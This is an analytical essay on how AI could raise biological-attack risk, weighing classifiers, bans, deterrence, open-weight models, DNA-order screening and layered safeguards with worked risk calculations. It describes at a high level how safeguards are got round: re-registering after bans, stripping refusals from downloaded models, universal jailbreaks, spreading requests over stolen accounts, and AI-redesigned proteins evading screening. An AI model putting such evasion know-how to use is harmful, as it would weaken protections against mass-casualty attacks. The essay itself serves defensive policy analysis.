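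A third account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a full grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. Monitoring for patterns in one person's behaviour works badly when a dozen people share an account, and few human reviewers could have intervened within the hour. But writing a grant application is very different from making a weapon, and the classifiers allowed it partly because the project focused on weakening a virus.

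The last two cases involved toxins. The classifiers let most of the work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices from recreating known weapons, not to evaluate experts' research on new compounds. The company concludes that it can safely offer advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence supports Klein's caution better than Weber's description. Anthropic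 also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These cases can't simply be added to the number of attempts, *A*, because even a company that can read the conversations may not be able to tell whether an attempt has taken place.

### Who fears getting caught

Detection can also prevent attacks by discouraging people from trying. Criminologists generally find that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime more than a harsher punishment does. Many offenders don't know what sentence they face, or care little about what will happen to them in ten years. This evidence comes from ordinary crimes, and biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure what deters them.

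If the same pattern holds, longer prison sentences would deter few additional attackers. In the United States, a biological weapons offence can already carry a life sentence. Raising the chance that an attacker is identified and reported to the police should deter more. A ban alone is a weak deterrent, even when it is likely, because a person who can open another account loses almost nothing. The operator of the chikungunya platform got around the first ban easily and had little reason to fear a second.

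A credible threat of a police report is more likely to deter people with something to lose. In Righetti's estimates, PhD biologists account for about three-quarters of today's risk, and being identified and reported could end their careers long before they had made a weapon. The threat won't deter people who are willing to die or don't care what happens to them, and it wouldn't deter every biologist with a career to protect. Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the anthrax letters, worked in biodefence.

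Would-be attackers who have already started may also give up. Righetti expects most of them to do so within a year anyway, and a ban or a police visit in the second month would give them another reason to stop, even if prosecutors never had enough evidence for a trial.

The threat of enforcement also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Some who ask about poisons out of curiosity would stop, which would leave fewer false alarms to review. But a toxicologist might avoid a useful tool, and a teenager with violent thoughts might no longer tell anyone about them.

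Deterrence depends on what people believe will happen, and some may have concluded that the risk is low from reports that OpenAI banned hundreds of users without telling the police. Companies could correct that impression by publishing how often they refer users to the police and how often the police act. They would have to keep the exact triggers secret, since knowing them would help people avoid detection. Even then, some people deterred from using a monitored service will switch to an unmonitored model.

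## Where enforcement does not reach

Classifiers, account reviews and bans have no effect on an attacker whose model nobody monitors. Let *u* be the share of attempts that rely on such a model, and let *m* stand here for the miss rate among all the other attempts. If nothing else stops the unmonitored attempts, the overall miss rate is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*

Suppose 20% of attackers use an unmonitored model and enforcement misses 1% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 20.8%. If enforcement missed only 0.1% of the rest, the overall rate would fall to 20.1%. Cutting the share of attackers using an unmonitored model from 20% to 19% instead would do more, lowering the overall rate to 19.8%.

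The share *u* can also rise when enforcement improves, because someone who is refused or banned can switch to an unmonitored model. If half of the people stopped by the monitored services did this, the overall miss rate in the example would be about 60%.

In these figures, every miss counts as equally dangerous, but an unmonitored model may help an attacker less than the best monitored one would. Let *r* be the attacker's chance of success with the unmonitored model, divided by their chance with the best monitored model if its safeguards failed. The adjusted miss rate is *u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × *m*.

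| Share of attackers using an unmonitored model (*u*) | Relative chance of success (*r*) | Adjusted miss rate if *m* is 1% | Adjusted miss rate if *m* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 20.8% | 20.1% |
| 20% | 25% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 100% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Better safeguards on the monitored models remove almost none of the risk in the top row but about three-quarters of the risk in the bottom row.

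Some attackers would succeed without AI, which limits how low *r* can go. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% for science graduates and from 20% to 40% for PhD biologists. So *r* is at least 9% for the graduates and 50% for the biologists, however bad the unmonitored model is.

### How far open-weight models trail

Most concern about unmonitored use focuses on open-weight models. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with an index of general capability that combines many benchmarks.

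Governments have measured the gap between open-weight and closed models more closely for cyber attacks than for biology. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

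The gap may have stopped shrinking. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, lagged by six to seven months in cyber capability, according to the summary on its *Open-weight models* page. The two organisations use different tests, so the difference between their estimates doesn't show that the gap has grown. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate it by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's general estimate would give about eight months.

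None of these figures measures biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to anything else. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team tested several open-weight models for biological risk and found them "quite comparable" to the leading models. If so, *r* may already be close to 100% for some kinds of help.

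A year earlier, OpenAI had found a more reassuring result. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyber attacks. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model that fell below the company's High level of biological risk. The test was sensible because it measured what a determined attacker could turn the model into, not just how it behaved on release. But open-weight models have improved a lot since then. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss scores 141 and o3 scores 147, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152.

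In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as on the cusp of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Six months later, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, judged to have similar general capabilities. GLM-5.2 may still be weaker in biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) doesn't settle this, because it covers how readily the model answers sensitive biological questions but not whether its answers are correct.

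### Safeguards after a download

Developers train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, as they do closed models, and some of this training is effective against ordinary users. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests. It answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

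A person who runs the model on their own computers doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can alter the model itself. Guerra's team found that removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models with requests that a terrorist might make, as CBS News reported in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. One of Meta's open-weight models scored 97 out of 100 for safety, but a version with its refusals removed scored about 3. Every version altered in this way failed the test. In September 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 collections of files advertised as uncensored models or models without safeguards.

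The test measured what the models provided, but not whether anyone could act on it. An altered model is also no more capable than the original. If it gives wrong advice about laboratory work, as the chatbots did in the trial by Hong and colleagues, removing its refusals only makes that wrong advice easier for an attacker to get.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because it often takes much more computing to undo than refusal training does. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tests this approach on specialised protein models. The filtering weakened the capabilities it targeted and left others largely intact, but its effects did not necessarily persist after further training.

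The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that can design DNA sequences, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Other researchers then partly restored the missing capability by training the model on viral data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving data out slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. Such retraining used to require experience in computational biology, but GovAI argues that AI coding assistants are lowering that requirement.

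Filtering could still be worth doing. Most of the increase in Righetti's scenario comes from people with limited training, who are the least able to repair a weakened model. But someone skilled could repair the model once and publish it for novices to download. Guerra says it is unclear whether developers will ever build safeguards that nobody can remove.

### Why developers release open models

AISI worries about the misuse of open-weight models but also describes their benefits. An organisation can run one without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change. Some safety research requires access to a model's parameters. Open models can also be much cheaper. One long attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

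Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that month urging governments not to ban open models. They accepted that the risks are real but argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

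The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* sets out the disagreement. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

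The argument from defence is weaker in biology. A software company can fix a fault and send the repair to every customer within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute. Open models could still help legitimate scientists whose requests the classifiers block, but vetted access to closed models would meet much of that need.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. When OpenAI or Anthropic discovers a weakness in a closed model, it can change the classifiers or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither for copies people have already downloaded. It therefore has to be confident about the risk before release, including the risk from methods that other people later invent to improve the model.

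### Weaker services, stolen models and design tools

Some attackers may not need an open-weight model, because a closed one with poor safeguards will do. Tech Against Terrorism found that open and closed models scored similarly before anyone altered them, and that three in five models overall failed. A model failed if it gave one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90. The result shows that attackers have many models to choose from, although the standard is strict and the result doesn't show how much the answers would help them.

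In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025), Steven Adler, who formerly led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, explains why such differences persist. He argues that once one company reaches a new capability, a handful of others usually follow within months, and that no US law at the time required them to take the same precautions. A company that delays a release for more careful testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Governments can correct these differences more easily than they can recall an open model, since a company that runs a closed service can add safeguards at any time.

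Theft is another route. Adler notes that Anthropic designed its security for Claude Opus 4 to stop many possible thieves but not all. A stolen copy of the newest model would be worse than an open-weight model in one respect, because it would be as capable as the best closed model from the first day. The added risk would depend on what the thief did with it. A government that stole a model and kept it secret would add few attackers to *u*, but if someone published the stolen files, every would-be attacker could use them.

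Specialised biological design tools, which work with proteins and genomes instead of conversation, are a different sort of gap. Developers usually release them as open-weight models. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only a handful have any safeguards. The main worry is that they could help someone design a pathogen worse than any in nature. Existing tools can't do that, according to CSIS, but they are improving. In August 2026 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, which infect bacteria and not people.

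Until recently, these tools were of little use to anyone without scientific training. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may make them more accessible by running several tools together and planning the experiments. Companies that offer biological design through a website and keep the underlying model private can at least see who their customers are, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some companies now do this.

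### Checking orders for DNA

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Checks on these orders can also stop attackers whose AI model nobody monitors. If such checks stopped half of the attempts that got past the AI companies, the 20.8% miss rate in the first example would fall to 10.4%, a much larger drop than from the tenfold improvement in safeguards.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how a company checks an order for a genetic sequence. The company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also investigates the customer, because a sequence that is normal for a vaccine laboratory would be alarming in an order from a private address. It then fills the order, delays it while staff ask questions, or rejects it.

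The comparison works best for known dangers. CSIS counts 63 pathogens and toxins on the main US list, or about 150 including those under export controls. A newly designed pathogen might resemble none of them. In October 2025 a Microsoft-led study in *Science* showed that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past the screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the tests were done on computers and that nobody showed the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The software's makers sent out fixes before the study appeared. The discovery was handled well partly because the researchers, like the screeners, wanted to prevent misuse.

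One remedy is to look for DNA sequences that would do something harmful, whether or not they resemble anything on a list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that a US standard would make this change on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised companies.

Screening may also become less effective as techniques change. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes screening, and have championed it for years. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), they write that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and that AI agents may defeat many current methods unless developers update their screening software. They remain optimistic about the fixes but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well.

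### Who has to screen

Many of the large DNA companies screen voluntarily, and for years no US rule made anyone do it. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties attached. It applies to anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, and they must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes what a supplier must do to qualify:

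- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- check who its customers are;
- report suspicious orders that it can't resolve;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, which should produce much better evidence than the suppliers' own assurances.

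The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money. This is a large omission because a lone attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but it is not required to. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

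*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, says that experts welcomed the policy but listed further gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted NIST would get the money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected to the 50-letter minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that researchers can alter a pathogen's genes without ordering synthetic DNA. Someone who stole a natural pathogen from a laboratory wouldn't need to order DNA either.

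Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening to private customers. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law that binds every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. Major US suppliers support legislation that covers the whole market, since it would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. A law would also be harder for a future president to undo than the present policy.

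A US screening law would bind only part of the DNA synthesis industry. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which wants the US and China to discuss screening in their talks on AI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins expects that access to the American market could spread screening further than diplomacy would, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell to American customers. Small companies that sell only in their own countries would not have this incentive.

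### Knowing where the gap is

ChinaTalk warns that a single lax supplier can defeat screening for everyone. As with AI providers, the risk depends on whether attackers can find the lax one. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of DNA companies to screen by 2030, and 90% of companies to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and nine in ten of those caught a given dangerous order, an attacker who picked a company at random would be caught 72% of the time. An attacker who knew which companies didn't screen could avoid being caught by ordering from one of them.

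For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want governments and companies to avoid revealing which suppliers are lax. But this secrecy keeps honest customers and journalists from putting pressure on companies that fail to screen, and it protects little if attackers can try one company after another. In the example, someone who ordered from five companies would have about an 81% chance of getting the material from at least one (1 − 0.72⁵). If the first rejected order led to an investigation that ended the attempt, the chance would be 28%. Reports of suspicious orders may therefore matter as much as the number of companies that screen.

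Open-weight models are publicly known, so the equivalent question is how many attackers would bother to use one. The records of AI companies suggest that many people don't look for alternatives. Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons even though open-weight models were already available. The operator of the chikungunya research platform returned to Claude within days of a ban, presumably because the alternatives were worse or less convenient. But these records can't be used to estimate *u*, because they include only people who used a monitored service. Tech Against Terrorism found just one extremist chatbot and no other sign that terrorist groups were using the models it tested, but private use of a downloaded model would leave little evidence for it to find.

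In the summer of 2026, restricting Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for cyber attacks, still limited what attackers could do. On a benchmark of software exploits, CAISI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a score of 21% and Mythos Preview 57%, so an attacker limited to the open model would have been much less capable. These scores don't support the view, held by some writers, that open-weight models have already made restrictions on closed models pointless in cyber security. Uren (2026), for example, argued in June that advances in open-weight models had settled the debate over whether to restrict Mythos.

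The protection is temporary, though. By late October, Epoch had found that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Restricting a closed model delays public access to its capabilities, and AISI values the delay because defenders can use it to prepare. Preparation takes longer in biology. The new US screening policy will take 340 days (about 11 months) to take full effect, while open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months on the estimates above. If the same lag applies to biology, an open-weight model could match today's best closed models before the policy is fully in force.

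## Combining the layers into a yearly risk

An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards may still face a DNA supplier that rejects the order and police who follow up a tip. Suppose each of the three controls misses 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attempts get past all three (0.1³). But if the attempts that beat one control also beat the other two, 10% get through, the same as with a single control. The individual miss rates are therefore not enough to calculate the combined rate.

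### When controls fail together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one weakness defeats several controls at once. A universal jailbreak can cause one, because it may get past both a model's refusal training and its classifiers. So can a stolen account, which passes the identity check and gives the attacker someone else's clean record.

A weakness shared by all the controls can greatly increase the risk even if few attackers exploit it. Suppose 1% of attempts use a method that defeats all three controls. Each control still misses 10% of attempts in total, and its other misses are independent of those of the other controls. About 1.07% of attempts then get past all three, roughly ten times as many as if all misses were independent. Adding a fourth control with the same weakness and the same 10% miss rate would lower this only to 1.01%. A fourth control that missed half of all attempts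 but didn't share the weakness would lower it to 0.54%.

Controls can also fail together because some attackers are more skilled than others, even if the controls have no technical flaw in common. Suppose beginners make 90% of attempts and experts make the other 10%. If each of three controls misses 1% of beginners' attempts and 91% of experts' attempts, each misses 10% of attempts overall. But 7.5% of attempts get past all three, and nearly all of those are by experts.

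AI could give more people this kind of all-round ability. In a RAND podcast (2026), Steph Guerra warns that models could help people make a biological weapon, get round the controls on materials, and design pathogens that don't exist in nature. Someone who gets past one model's safeguards might therefore become better at evading a DNA supplier's checks too. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) notes that language models can now give meaningful guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, while biological design tools can create new proteins. The guidance makes up for a lack of skill, and the new designs make it harder to screen orders against a list of known dangers. Progress in AI can weaken two barriers at once, even though different organisations maintain them and they share no software.

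### Looking for shared weaknesses

The most direct way to check whether controls fail independently is to try the same attacks on several of them. If two controls each let through 100 of 1,000 attacks and their failures are independent, about ten attacks should pass both. If 60 pass both, most of the failures have something in common, and the testers can examine those 60 to find out what it is.

In Sharma and colleagues' test of Anthropic's classifiers, the classifier that checked answers let through about a quarter of the harmful ones that had already got past refusal training and a classifier on the questions. The published results don't include how many harmful answers the same classifier lets through when it works alone, which a reader would need to tell whether the failures were independent.

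Clymer and colleagues avoid multiplying separate failure rates by having their red team attack almost the whole system at once. If one jailbreak defeats both the refusals and the classifiers, the team needs fewer hours to succeed, and the test records that. But a separate team tests account bans, so the tests could miss some dependence between bans and the other layers. For example, an attacker with a supply of stolen accounts might spread requests across them so that no account looks suspicious, and might need less time than the two test results added together suggest.

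A developer can't test DNA suppliers and the police together, but it can list what each control relies on. For example, two suppliers that use the same screening software share its blind spots, and a monitor trained on the same examples as a classifier may overlook the same requests. Without evidence that the controls fail independently, the cautious assumption is that they fail together. Even then, the combined miss rate can't be higher than that of the best single control, which is 10% in the opening example.

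### From hours of effort to expected harm

Many developers' tests end with a bypass rate or a number of hours. Clymer and colleagues turn the hours into an estimate of yearly harm. They use the estimate in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their hypothetical developer has to show that its safeguarded model adds no more than a set amount to expected harm. The argument covers novices who spend more than two weeks on an attack.

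The calculation combines three kinds of information: how long people are willing to spend on an attack, how their chance of success grows with the time they spend, and how much time the safeguards add. The red team supplies the last of these. For the others, the developer relies on expert judgement and on tests of what the model can do. In slightly simplified notation, the quantities are as follows:

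- *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one.
- *f*(*t*) describes how attackers are distributed by the time *t* they are willing to spend.
- *p*₀(*t*), *p*₁(*t*) and *p*₂(*t*) are the chances of success after time *t* with no model, with an unsafeguarded model and with a safeguarded model.
- *Q* is the number of harmful requests a person makes per week when nothing blocks them.
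- *E*(*r*) is the total time a person needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

The expected harm without the model, *R*₀, and with the safeguarded model, *R*₂, are

*R*₀ = *aD* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*₂ = *aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral takes each possible length of time, multiplies the chance of success after that long by the share of attackers who would spend that long, and adds up the results. The harm that the model is responsible for is then

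*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀

The paper prints *p*₁ instead of *p*₀ in the equation for *R*₀. This must be a mistake, because the paper defines *R*₀ as the harm when there is no model. As printed, the equation would compare the safeguarded model with an unsafeguarded one, and *U* could never be above zero, however dangerous the model was.

The remaining equation shows what safeguards do to the chance of success:

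*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

Without safeguards, someone who needs *r* answers gets them after *r*/*Q* weeks. With safeguards, the same person gets the same answers *E*(*r*) weeks later and has the same chance of success. Safeguards therefore reduce risk in this model only by making people run out of patience.

Leaving out *D* gives the expected number of catastrophes, λ. The integral then takes the place of *m* × *s* in the earlier formula, since it accounts for both attempts that safeguards stop and attempts that fail for other reasons.

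### A worked example

Suppose 100 people attempt an attack each year. Of these, 70 are willing to spend four weeks on it, 25 are willing to spend 12 weeks and five are willing to spend 40. The attack takes ten weeks with a model without safeguards, and anyone who finishes the work has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Without safeguards, 30 people can finish, so λ is 0.30 and the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 26%. If safeguards add four weeks, the attack takes 14 weeks and only the five most persistent people can finish. That reduces λ to 0.05 and the yearly chance to 4.9%. These figures use 100 attempts a year, which is far more than Righetti's central estimates imply. With five attempts a year, each λ would be a twentieth as large.

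How much of the remaining risk comes from the model depends on what people could do without it. If the work takes 30 weeks without AI, the same five people could have finished anyway, so the safeguarded model adds nothing to the expected harm, although λ is still 0.05. If the work takes 50 weeks without AI, nobody could have finished, so all of the remaining risk comes from the model.

The table shows how the result changes with the time that safeguards add.

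| Weeks added by safeguards | Weeks needed in total | People who can finish | λ | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 1 | 11 | 30 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 4 | 14 | 5 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 30 | 5 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 31 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The first week of delay doesn't reduce the risk, and neither do most of the weeks between the fourth and the thirty-first. Real attackers wouldn't fall into three distinct groups, so the risk would change more gradually. Still, doubling the time a developer's red team needs may not halve the risk, because the benefit depends on how many attackers would give up during the extra time, which a red team can't measure.

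A more capable model could undo the gain even if its safeguards were just as good. If the new model cut the work from ten weeks to three, the same four weeks of delay would bring the total to seven, and 30 people could finish again. λ would return to 0.30, its value for the older model without safeguards.

The example also contains a less obvious kind of dependence. Suppose DNA suppliers' checks would add four weeks, as the model's safeguards do. Without those safeguards, the checks would cut the number of people who can finish from 30 to five, so each control alone lets through one person in six. With both controls, all five would still finish, because they are willing to spend 40 weeks and the work would take 18. Multiplying the two rates would wrongly predict that one in 36 gets through, or less than one person a year. Two controls that work by using up an attacker's patience will tend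 to stop the same people. A control that could stop the remaining five would have to work differently, for instance by getting them arrested.

### When a jailbreak spreads

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the safeguards no longer delay anyone, and λ in the example returns to 0.30. Suppose this happens in one year out of ten and the jailbreak works all year. The average λ is then 0.075, and the jailbreak year accounts for 40% of the expected catastrophes.

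The damage is smaller if the developer responds quickly. Clymer and colleagues simulate a service in which attackers start at random times and a universal jailbreak appears partway through. From that day, the model helps everyone as if it had no safeguards, and attackers who have already started continue at a faster pace. Risk rises gradually because most attackers still have a lot of work left. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit. The developer has promised to respond within one month by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access to the model.

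The worked example shows why the speed of the developer's response matters. If the four weeks of delay are spread evenly over the work, a month without safeguards cuts the time an attacker needs by about 1.7 weeks, to 12.3 weeks. The 25 people willing to spend 12 weeks would still give up just before they finish. If the developer took five weeks to respond, some of them would need exactly 12 weeks and could finish.

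The three-month figure depends on the example settings that Clymer and colleagues chose, and they call the one-month deadline arbitrary. The three months start when the jailbreak appears, even if the developer doesn't know about it. If it went unnoticed for ten weeks, a developer that then took a month to respond would be too late, though a jailbreak that few people know about would also help fewer attackers. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't affect how many people attempt an attack, but news that a leading model will now answer anything could attract people who had not thought an attack possible.

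The developer in the paper can withdraw its model at any time, which gives it a last resort if a repair is impossible. Withdrawing the model would stop attackers from getting further help, but they would still have the answers they had already received.

### What the model leaves out

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say that some of its assumptions are false. They think a developer can deal with this by choosing cautious values. But a method that consistently overestimates the risk would burden companies needlessly and might raise so many false alarms that people ignore it.

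One assumption, that the number of attempts stays fixed whatever the model can do, isn't cautious. Righetti expects more people to try once their odds improve. A developer could allow for this by using a larger *a* with the model than without it, but has little evidence on how much larger it should be.

The method also works poorly for attacks that need only a few requests. The red team's hours matter less if an attacker has to get past the safeguards only once, and a one-month response is too slow if the attacker can cause the harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem. They also point out that when there are many routes to harm, it is hard to write test requests that represent them all. Their method therefore suits a long biological project better than much of cybercrime.

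Even for a long project, the conclusion depends on about ten separate claims. For example, the test requests must resemble what real attackers would ask, the red team must be more competent than those attackers, and the model must behave the same way in tests as in use. If each of ten claims independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%. One false claim wouldn't necessarily put the risk over the limit, because the developer has built in a margin. But several of the most important claims, including the inputs to the calculation, rest on expert judgement.

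The model is still useful for comparing kinds of protection. Faster vaccines reduce *D*, and stricter control of materials reduces the chance of success with or without AI. In the example with safeguards, halving *D* would halve the expected harm, while another week of delay from the safeguards would not change it.

### What experts expect

Another way to get a yearly figure is to ask experts for an overall estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again assuming AI had reached certain abilities, and again with protective measures in place.

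| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 | The same risk every year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% | 4% |

The protective measures remove most of the increase in the last two rows. AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline of 0.3% without them and 0.1 with them, so about a ninth of the added risk remains. This estimate is rough because the median expert may be a different person in each row, and because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI.

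If the safeguards and the screening each missed 10% of the danger and failed independently, only 1% of the added risk would remain. The experts gave no miss rates, so they may have expected the two measures to fail together, or they may have thought that each would miss more than 10%.

The estimate of 0.4% also depends on strong assumptions about enforcement. The experts had to assume that the most capable models all have closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, and that the major economies legally require DNA suppliers to check both customers and orders. Neither condition holds today, because of open-weight models and gaps in DNA screening. If a fifth of the added risk came from people whom the measures didn't reach, the estimate would rise to about 0.57% under the coverage formula from the previous section.

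The row for the virology test may look like a forecast for the present, because AI has already passed that test. Most participants in the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, had not expected this until after 2030, but the researchers then tested leading models and found that they had already reached the standard. The institute names OpenAI's o3 as one that matches the top team. If the row is taken literally, the median expert should now put the risk at 1.5%.

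Later evidence makes that figure look too high. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included o3, found no clear benefit for beginners. After hearing that result, the institute's later panel put the risk for 2028 at 0.2%. The two panels had different members and used slightly different definitions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The most likely explanation is that the first panel treated a high score on the virology test as a sign of practical help that the models didn't yet give. The estimates for AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza avoid this problem because they assume the practical help, but no one has shown that current models provide it.

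The figures are close to Righetti's estimates of 0.15% today and 1.1% with an AI coach, although his scenario excludes accidents and includes smaller epidemics. Agreement between several sets of expert guesses gives some reassurance that no single calculation is badly wrong, but a long record of real attacks would be stronger evidence.

### RAND's nine measures

The survey considered two protective measures. RAND (2026) proposed nine measures in a plan published that August, and says that together they could meaningfully lower the risk of a biological attack that uses AI. Guerra, the lead author, says today's safeguards are scattered across companies and governments, and nobody designed them to work together.

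| Purpose | Number of measures | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models; vetted access to sensitive systems |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of biological products and their buyers |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use; sharing of warning signs |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning of outbreaks; tracing of attackers; rapid response |

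The plan covers only disasters at least ten times the size of Covid-19. Guerra puts confirmed Covid-19 deaths at about seven million, so the threshold would be around 70 million, hundreds of times higher than the survey's. She argues that such events aren't hard to imagine, since the 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. Measures suited to preventing disasters this large may not suit an attack that kills thousands, which might involve a poison or a disease that doesn't spread.

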